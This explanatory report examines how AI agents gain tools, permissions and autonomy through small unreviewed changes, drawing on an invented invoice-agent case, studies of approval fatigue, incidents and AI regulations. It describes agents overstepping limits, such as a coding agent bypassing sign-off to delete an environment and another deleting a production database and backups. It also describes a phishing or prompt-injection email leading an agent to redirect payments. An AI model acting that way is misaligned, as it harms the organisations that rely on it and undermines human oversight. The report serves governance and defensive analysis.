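# Preventing AI agents from gaining tools, permissions and autonomy through small unreviewed steps

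## How an AI agent's powers grow between reviews

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions over many steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to process documents, answer customers' questions and write software. Before putting an agent to work, a careful company reviews what it can reach, what could go wrong and who would notice. But the agent keeps changing after the review. It gets access to another database, or starts sending emails that a member of staff used to send, and each change looks too small to justify another review. After enough of these changes, the agent has a set of powers that nobody approved as a whole. Governments have faced a similar problem in environmental law since about 1970, when they began to require assessments before large projects and found that a developer could present one large project as several small ones.

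### What can grow

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans its next step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats, while the software around it turns its text into actions and returns the results. A tool is a function that the agent can call when it acts, such as searching a database or sending an email. A permission is what the surrounding systems allow the agent to do with its tools. For example, an agent may have a tool for making payments, but the payment system may refuse any payment that a person hasn't approved. Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person approving or checking it.

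Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, group the ways an agent can become more powerful into three. Competence is what the agent is skilled enough to work out or plan. Affordance is what its tools let it attempt. Authority is what other systems will permit. One can easily grow without the others. A better model with the same tools is more skilled but can't take any new kind of action, and a new tool without permission to use it produces only error messages. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give the example of an employee who can do a task alone but still has to ask first.

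An agent's skill does not determine its autonomy either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. Its example is an agent that keeps the same model, tools and computer across five levels of autonomy, while the user has a smaller part in the work at each level.

Researchers in this field don't use terms consistently, and "capability" causes the most confusion. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses it for the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses it for what a system can do under ideal conditions, and has separate terms for the resources around the system and for its permissions. The confusion matters in practice because most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks of capability, meaning scores on set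 tasks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests. A company that relied on those benchmarks would notice that a model had become stronger but could not tell from them that the person or system approving payments had changed.

An increment is a single change that adds to an agent's tools, permissions, autonomy or skill. A review threshold is the size or kind of change for which a rule requires a new assessment.

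Expanding an agent's access in small steps is often good practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends that organisations start an agent with little access, widen it in phases as they come to understand the agent, and evaluate continuously to decide when to widen access and when to take it back. Problems start when organisations keep widening access without that evaluation.

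### The invoice agent

In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. In the version the company reviews, the agent reads the invoice mailbox and drafts payments, and a clerk approves each one. The payment system sends money only to the bank account in the supplier's record, which the agent cannot change. Company policy requires a new review after any "major change" but lets the manager who runs the agent decide what counts as major. Seven changes follow over the next nine months.

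| Step | Month | Change | What grows | Why it passes as minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The agent can read supplier records | Tools | It only looks things up |
| 2 | 2 | Payments up to €500 go out unapproved | Permissions, autonomy | The sums are small and the clerk rejected almost none |
| 3 | 4 | That limit rises to €2,000 | Permissions, autonomy | The rule exists already; one number changes |
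| 4 | 5 | The agent may email suppliers | Tools | The emails are routine queries |
| 5 | 6 | The agent may edit supplier records, including bank details | Tools, permissions | It already reads the same records |
| 6 | 8 | A stronger model replaces the one the reviewers tested | Skill | The job is the same, with fewer mistakes |
| 7 | 9 | The agent runs overnight and starts helper agents | Autonomy, tools | Invoices stop piling up before morning |

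Each reason in the last column makes sense, and a manager who heard them one at a time, some weeks apart, would probably accept them all.

Suppose a stranger writes to the invoice mailbox, posing as a supplier, to say that the firm has changed banks. Before the first change, the worst likely outcome was a bad draft on the clerk's screen. After step 4, the agent could pay small invoices alone, but the money still went to the account on file, so a false invoice in a real supplier's name would have paid the real supplier. Step 5 removes that protection because the agent can now change the bank details itself. It reads the email, updates the record and pays the next invoice under €2,000 into the stranger's account, with no person involved. The email need not be sophisticated, since similar letters fool human clerks too. It might also contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that the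 model treats it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate gives phishing emails aimed at mail-reading agents as its example of that attack.

Step 5 was dangerous because of the powers the agent already had. Editing bank details would have been fairly safe while the clerk still approved every payment and checked the account. If the company had allowed the editing first and the unapproved payments last, the danger would have begun with the first €500 limit. The danger comes from combining three powers: reading mail from outsiders, changing where money goes and sending money without approval. A reviewer can't judge the risk of the latest change without knowing what the agent can already do, and may not have been told.

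*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states this formally. Its model has a set of capabilities and a list of rules, and a rule such as ({u₁, u₂}, {f}) means that anything holding both u₁ and u₂ can reach f. The closure of a set is the set plus everything the rules make reachable from it. With only that rule, {u₁} and {u₂} are each their own closure, but the closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}. If a policy forbids f, an agent with u₁ and an agent with u₂ can each pass inspection but fail when combined. The theorem is about combining agents, but the same reasoning applies to one agent that gains capabilities one at a time. For the invoice agent, the rule has three conditions, and step 5 supplies the missing one.

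Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 task runs from public benchmarks, 42.6 per cent contained at least one joint dependency. This shows that such dependencies are common in multi-tool work, but the figure does not measure how often they cause harm. A computer can quickly work out the closure from written rules. Writing the rules is harder, because a reviewer who has not thought of the bank-details fraud will leave out the rule that describes it.

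Steps 6 and 7 come after the hole has opened, and their effects are harder to predict. The stronger model might see through a crude fraud that fooled its predecessor, or it might carry out a planted instruction more competently. Either way, the tests in the original review were run on a model the agent no longer uses. Running the agent overnight removes the people who might have noticed something odd on a screen, even though it adds no permissions. A company that turns on helper agents for speed may never ask whose permissions they use. Zhang and Zhang hold that an agent's right to create a helper doesn't justify giving the helper all of the agent's permissions.

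Published scales of agent autonomy would not necessarily have stopped any of this. Zheng and colleagues, who all work at ExxonMobil companies, define five levels of allowed autonomy. At the third level, a person approves the agent's actions, the actions are reversible, or a safeguard limits the damage. At the fourth, people set goals and limits in advance but do not approve individual actions, and the framework requires much stronger justification. The invoice agent as reviewed belongs no higher than the third level. A lenient reviewer could still place it there after step 2, since a €500 cap is arguably a safeguard, and could say the same of a €2,000 cap. By step 7 the agent looks very much like a fourth-level system, but it is hard to say in which month it became one.

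*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes sorting actions by kind instead, because the same agent does both trivial and serious things. Its classes include read-only inspection, reversible local edits, external communication and financial transactions, each with its own permission and checkpoint. This works better for the invoice agent, because unapproved payments and emails to suppliers each stand out as a new kind of action. Changing bank details is harder to classify, because the edit looks reversible but the payment that follows may not be.

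The closest published parallel is a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The procurement agent had too much access from its first day, while the invoice agent ends up in a similar position even though its original review was sound.

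### Why the changes happen

One possible cause is that a team deliberately splits a large expansion of an agent's powers into several small requests, knowing that a proposal for the whole expansion would go to a full review. The incentive is clear, but there seems to be no published case of a team doing this with an AI agent.

Convenience is the more ordinary cause. The clerk is tired of approving €40 bills, and the manager has a backlog. These can be good reasons for dropping an approval step as well as excuses. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests wear down a reviewer's attention until approval becomes a reflex, and a clerk in that state was giving the company little protection even before step 2 ended the review of small payments. Convenience can also widen an agent's access through code changes that managers never see. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires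 a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) describes a software platform that is moving its agents from broad credentials, valid across a whole workspace, to narrow ones for each task. Several releases later, a coding agent working from an out-of-date copy of the code adds a connection to another service and reuses an old helper function that still hands out the broad credential. The patch gives the deployed agent more access than its task allows. This case appears to be an illustration rather than a recorded incident, but programmers will recognise the shortcut. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) includes real incidents in which permissions that users gave for one purpose spread to wider activities.

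Some changes happen without anyone at the company deciding on them. Microsoft lets customers of its cloud service choose how a deployed model is updated. One setting moves the deployment to the new default version automatically, and another moves it when the old version expires. Customers who opt out of automatic upgrades must switch by hand before the old model retires, or their deployments stop working. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, which leaves time for some tests if the notice reaches someone who knows the invoice agent depends on that model. InfoQ (2026) reported on a Microsoft service that routes requests among a pool of models. Microsoft updates the pool without changing the service's address, so teams on the default configuration receive new models without redeploying anything. A new model in the pool can change which tools an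 agent selects. Step 6 could easily happen this way, under an update setting that someone chose perhaps a year earlier, without anyone choosing the new model for the job.

Because these causes differ, a rule that addresses one can miss another. A ban on evasion applies to the team that splits its proposal but not to the tired clerk's manager, who isn't evading anything. A duty to seek review before making a large change doesn't catch an automatic update, because no one submits a proposal.

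### The same problem in environmental law

An environmental impact assessment is a study, made before a decision, of how a proposed project would affect its surroundings. The United States has required such studies nationally since the National Environmental Policy Act became law on 1 January 1970. Under the act, a federal agency must prepare a detailed statement before it takes an action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The statement informs decision-makers and the public, and usually compares the proposal with alternatives. The word "significantly" sets a threshold for review, so someone must decide what to measure against it. A motorway through a forest is significant, but its first three kilometres may not be if they are assessed alone. A developer might divide the road to avoid the study, or a highway department might build it in sections because it is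 funded one year at a time. A forest can also disappear without any overall plan, as a hundred landowners each clear a small plot. Regulators and courts therefore had to work out when several pieces make one project, and how to count the harm from projects that are related only by the place they affect.

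## What is known about how permissions and autonomy expand in use

There is good evidence that people give agents more autonomy as they get used to them, but only indirect evidence that they seldom take permissions back. The evidence that gradual growth in permissions and autonomy causes harm is a handful of published incidents, most of which fit that pattern only loosely. Nearly all the data comes from software development, where people first used agents on a large scale, so companies that use agents for other work, such as processing invoices, have to reason by analogy.

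### How approval becomes routine

Coding agents often stop to ask whether they may run a command or change a file. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people answer. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the interviews to design a survey, which 115 people completed. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after enough similar requests. Another, describing a three-hour deadline, said they had no intention of reading anything.

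Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or time pressure rather than a preference. Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past decisions, so they could turn a tired person's clicks into a standing permission. The manager in the invoice example made the same inference from the clerk's approvals at step 2.

The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and many were recruited through social media and professional contacts. About three quarters said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Such users would probably have checked step 5, which let the agent edit bank details, more carefully than step 3, which changed one number.

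In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent from the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient generally.

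Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the fall in scrutiny better than justified trust does, because a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. This inference is doubtful, since people normally check less of the work they trust. The study establishes that scrutiny fell, but the fall may have been reasonable, because the agents may have improved during the year and the study did not measure code quality.

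*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, controlled what reviewers saw. While 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent, Claude Code, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that decline, but more than four in five testers did not refuse the command even near the start. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

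In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, which suggests that they do refuse when a question seems worth reading.

Letting people set permission rules in advance doesn't necessarily reduce overreach by agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action separately. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and of the 148 excessive actions that went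 ahead, people had approved 133 when asked.

An agent's autonomy can grow without anyone changing a setting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when human approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration or the company's policy indicates.

### Autonomy and experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. At the time, the product asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Some of the increase may come from people discovering the setting and adjusting it. Some may also come from selection, since people who run 750 sessions within a few months may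 have been keener to delegate from the beginning.

There is less evidence on unattended work. Anthropic measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

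Anthropic's August figures show that people also grant permanent permissions. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude run certain commands without asking, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Almost all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command, such as one that allows every Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

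From 14 August, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already set another default. Many users stopped approving actions one by one because a supplier changed a setting, much as the invoice agent could receive a new model at step 6. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

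### Trust that the agent has earned

Users may delegate more because agents have shown they can do the work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8 per cent of respondents stepped back after an agent had performed reliably. Anthropic found that its own staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often than new ones, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

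The people who delegate most also seem to know more about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which a model rated each user's knowledge of the task from the transcript. An expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions and a novice's about five. Sessions by users with at least intermediate knowledge had a verified success rate of 28 to 33 per cent, against 15 per cent for novices. That experts delegate more than novices suggests that carelessness is not the main reason for delegating.

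In coding, this explanation is probably right much of the time. A programmer can test an agent's work and often undo a mistake, whereas a supplier payment is harder to reverse. Anthropic acknowledges that trust may grow differently where checking is harder. Stepping in also requires someone to be watching, and nobody is once the invoice agent runs overnight.

An agent's good record is evidence only about the kinds of situation it has faced. Suppose the invoice agent has handled 300 payments without an error. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent, if future payments resemble past ones. If none of the 300 involved a forged change of bank details, the manager has learned almost nothing about how the agent would handle one. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore proposes widening an agent's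 authority one class of action at a time, without counting its record in one class towards another. Months of correct small payments would then not have counted in favour of step 5.

### Whether anyone takes permissions back

No published study seems to have followed a group of agents over time and counted the permissions that people removed. Experts have warned that permissions build up, but the two warnings below include no counts. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the software that connects agents to tools, describes "permission accumulation over time", in which new features bring requests for more access and nobody reduces the access when a feature is removed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies list privilege first among the security risks from agents, and MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* names "privilege creep" as one of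 the dangers in their guidance.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured excess access at a single moment in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to teach an agent a new job. It counted a skill as over-privileged if it took a sensitive action that the user's request did not authorise or that the task did not need. For example, one skill for tracking working hours also sent the report to an outside recipient and collected details of the user's computer. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590, or just under 10 per cent, met this definition. Many of them may have been over-privileged when they were first published, so the figure is weak evidence of how access accumulates over time.

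Data on credentials offer indirect evidence of how agents' permissions expand. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that offer tools to agents. It found that 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which commonly work until they expire or someone revokes them. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue narrower, shorter-lived access.

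*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined the revision histories of 6,145 files that configure coding agents and found that 58 per cent had no recorded change since they were created. This is weak evidence of neglect, because half of such files were no more than about four months old and only about 0.5 per cent stated any permissions.

A permission can persist while inactive, as with the standing rules in Claude Code. While the automated check is on, the software suspends the broadest rules, because they would let commands skip the check. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches modes.

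This pattern is to be expected because a missing permission stops the work and someone complains that day, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites research on 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8 per cent of which had more privileges than they needed, and says that excess authority persists because its holders rarely use it. The same paper notes that agents often choose a tool with more privileges when one with fewer would do, so they may use excess authority that a person would have left unused.

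### Whether the growth causes harm

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* provides the largest collection of cases. It sorts 695 incidents from two public repositories of AI failures into 12 categories. Of these, 44 incidents, about 6 per cent, fall under "overextension of delegated authority", its term for permissions or decisions that spread beyond their original purpose. In 28 of the 44, the agent was working with high autonomy.

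These are counts of publicly reported incidents, not rates, and one incident can fall into several categories. The collection excludes cases without an actual failure or harm, so it can't show how many agents gained authority without causing trouble. It also misses most failures that companies caught internally. A far larger category, with 261 incidents, covers agents that went beyond what the user had asked for in the current task, which can happen on an agent's first day of use.

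One of the 44 incidents involved Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon. In December 2025, Kiro had the elevated access of an engineer at Amazon's cloud business while it worked on a bug. That access let it bypass the rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. This was at least the second such disruption within months, but Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

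A coding agent doing a routine task at the software company PocketOS used an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed it to delete live data, and the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

Kiro received an engineer's access all at once, and the PocketOS token was too powerful for its stated purpose, so neither agent had gained its powers in small steps. As with the invoice agent, nobody had compared everything the agent could do with what its job required. Microsoft's Copilot assistant comes closer to a case of a permission that outlasted its reason. Copilot kept returning stored content, including keys and access tokens, from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The problem was that old access persisted, and again there was no series of new grants.

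Anthropic's August figures give reason to doubt that fewer human approvals must lead to more harm, at least when another check replaces them. The figures cover Claude Code sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those under the automated check. A model did the grading, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work.

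## Which changes trigger a review under current AI rules

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York would not require anyone to review the invoice agent again after any of its seven changes. One EU rule is broad enough to cover several of the changes, but it applies only to systems whose purpose the law treats as high-risk, and paying suppliers is not such a purpose. The two American laws apply to the companies that train the largest models. Those companies' own policies mostly work the same way.

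### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for particular uses in eight listed areas, among them employment, education and law enforcement. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer.

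The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, such a change requires a new conformity assessment even if the system stays with its current deployer. An outside company that makes the change becomes the provider and is responsible for the new assessment.

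*Recital 128*, the European Commission's explanatory note, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires that compliance "is affected", so lawyers could disagree about whether a change triggers a review when nobody has measured its effects.

The definition can cover changes to a system's tools and autonomy. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of new functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously. It recommends that official guidance also consider changes to safeguards and human oversight. When a system is reassessed, the EU's general guide to product rules lets providers skip tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

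If a system continues to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider might document that it will retrain a CV-screening system every year on recent applications, and set limits on how far the results may shift. Retraining within those limits needs no new assessment, but a larger shift might. CERRE points out that providers can choose how much the first assessment covers, and a broad one leaves fewer changes to reassess later.

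The definition has no rule for a series of small changes. It uses the initial assessment as the baseline, so a provider could compare today's system with the one it originally assessed and see how much has changed in total. But the definition refers to "a change", so a provider that finds each update minor has no clear duty to make that comparison.

Interactions between systems create a similar gap. In a hypothetical hospital example from CERRE, one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The scoring system's provider recalibrates it under a planned change, which is exempt. The alarm system then receives scores unlike those its provider tested it on, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend high-risk classification to interconnected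 and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would mean considering actions together across systems, but would not address changes that build up over time.

A system can also become high-risk gradually. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. HR staff use it to summarise CVs, and some later ask it to compare candidates systematically. A company that changes a general system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but it is unclear when these employees' use amounts to such a change. The assistant never had a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for comparison.

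The provider first judges whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider can't avoid the classification merely by asserting that its system excludes high-risk uses.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

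The amended law also exempts high-risk systems already in use on the start date unless their design changes significantly "as from that date", although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore expand a recruitment agent in small steps until December 2027, and later changes would be measured against the expanded agent.

### Changes to general-purpose models

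The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models inside most agents. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ operations for any other model.

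The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach this level and describes the test as forward-looking. Giving an agent a new tool or a wider permission requires no training, so neither counts under this test, however much it changes what the agent can do. In its answer, the Commission also does not say whether a company that modifies a model several times must add up the computing power used each time.

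The Commission counts all versions that the original developer builds from the same large training run as one model. A release with a new name may therefore not legally be a new model. It may also qualify for the grace period until August 2027 that the Act gives to models already on the market in August 2025.

Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once the cumulative computing power used to train it passes 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and may take the model's autonomy and use of tools into account.

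The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to update their report on a systemic-risk model when their reasons for accepting its risks no longer hold, for example because the model has gained access to more tools or the way other systems use it has materially changed. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Together, these commitments are the closest EU practice comes to a rule against letting small changes accumulate without review, but they don't bind the developers' customers.

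### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The statute counts operations used in later fine-tuning and other material modifications toward that total. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

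Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Its required contents include assessing risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company (Mayer Brown, 2025). SB 53 doesn't define a substantial modification, so each large developer sets its own threshold for when a changed model requires a new report, and must explain in the framework how it determines this. Outsiders can at least compare the published threshold with what the developer does.

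The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update key definitions by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends updates, which take effect only if the Legislature adopts them.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed amendments to the state's RAISE Act in March 2026 and that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its trigger closely follows California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Act doesn't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them. It therefore doesn't cover the company with the invoice agent.

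### What the developers require of themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain an explicit rule for accumulated change. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way, which meant that it met either of two conditions. The first was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. For example, doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the methods would count as a fourfold increase. The second was six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic measured this work in calendar time because it had no better way to measure the gains.

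The rule was cumulative because its baseline was the last model to have had a full assessment. Suppose each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The third model after an assessment would have about 3.4 times the effective compute of the assessed model, and the fourth about 5.1 times, so the fourth would pass the fourfold threshold and trigger a review. If each model were compared only with its predecessor, none would ever reach the threshold. The six-month condition was cruder because it was based on time rather than improvement, but nobody could avoid it by dividing the work into smaller pieces.

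The first version of the policy, in 2023, set the interval at three months. Anthropic lengthened it because the shorter cycle had led staff to prioritize frequent evaluations rather than thorough ones.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced these triggers. Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. If it deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it would also explain how that model affected the analysis. Regular reports can cover many small changes without anyone having to decide that a threshold has been crossed. But the new version drops the fourfold multiple and leaves Anthropic to judge what counts as significantly more capable.

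OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical triggers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for one at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions rely more on judgement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a further risk assessment when a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

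OpenAI's April 2025 version was wider. It covered agentic systems that substantially advanced the frontier of capability, including important ones used only inside the company. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as major new features, if earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer applied. What OpenAI built around a model could therefore require a reassessment even if the model itself had not changed. But the framework focused on severe harms, and OpenAI decided whether its earlier reports still applied.

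### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should assess an agent before deployment, considering which data and outside systems it can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, whether its actions are reversible, and how autonomous it is. They should then limit its tools and permissions, decide which actions need a person's approval, introduce the agent gradually and monitor it.

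These are the right things to measure for the invoice agent. Repeating the assessment at step 5 would reveal that the agent could now edit bank details and that payments are hard to reverse. But organisations decide for themselves how much has to change before they repeat it.

| Rule | What is measured | Baseline | Are small changes added together? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification (from December 2027) | Compliance and intended purpose of a high-risk system | Initial conformity assessment, including planned changes | No express rule | Provider, supervised by national authorities |
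| EU test for modifying a general-purpose model | Computing power used for the modification | A third of the original training, or a fixed figure | Not addressed in the Commission's answer | The modifier, supervised by the Commission |
| EU code of practice | Whether the reasons for accepting a model's risks still hold | Last model report | Partly, through six-monthly updates | Developer, supervised by the Commission |
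| California SB 53 | Whether a frontier model is new or substantially modified | Existing model | Training compute is; otherwise left to the developer | Developer, with enforcement by the Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Existing model | No general rule for small changes | Developer, under state enforcement |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Effective compute and months of capability work | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Yes | Anthropic |
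| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risks of its models, and significant gains in capability | Latest risk report | Partly, through reports every three to six months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability and conditions of deployment | Existing capability and safeguards reports | No fixed total | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New capabilities and performance | Earlier risk assessment | No fixed total | Google DeepMind |
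| Singapore's agent framework | Access, reversibility and autonomy | Assessment before deployment | Left to the organisation | The organisation |

### The invoice agent under these rules

The EU's rule on substantial modification does not apply to the invoice agent, because handling invoices is not a high-risk use. The Commission writes in its answers to common questions that "in principle, the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications." When the Commission proposed the Act, one estimate was that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements under it.

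The rules on models don't apply to the company either. It hasn't trained a model, so it falls far below the EU's compute threshold and isn't a frontier developer under California or New York law. Step 6, in which a stronger model replaces the old one, is the only step likely to coincide with a legal duty. If the replacement is a new frontier model, California requires its developer to publish a transparency report before deploying it, and the developer will probably have assessed the model under its own framework too. Those assessments cover dangers such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They wouldn't test whether a letter about a change of bank can fool one company's invoice agent.

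That leaves the company's own policy, under which the manager judges what counts as a "major change". A frontier developer in California makes a similar judgement, but has to publish its criteria and answer to the state's Attorney General.

The result would be different if the company used a similar agent to screen job applicants and the EU's high-risk rules already applied. Letting the agent reject some applicants without a person's approval, the equivalent of step 2, would almost certainly count as a substantial modification unless the provider had planned and assessed it from the start, because human oversight is one of the requirements. Letting the agent edit applicants' records, as in step 5, probably would too, since errors could affect later decisions. A new model, as in step 6, might also count if it performed differently from the one the provider had tested.

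Step 3, which raises an existing limit, is harder to classify. CERRE discusses a comparable case in which an HR department lowers its shortlist cut-off through a vendor-supplied setting. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same, and CERRE considers the law unclear on this point. Read access (step 1) and routine emails (step 4) could well count as minor changes.

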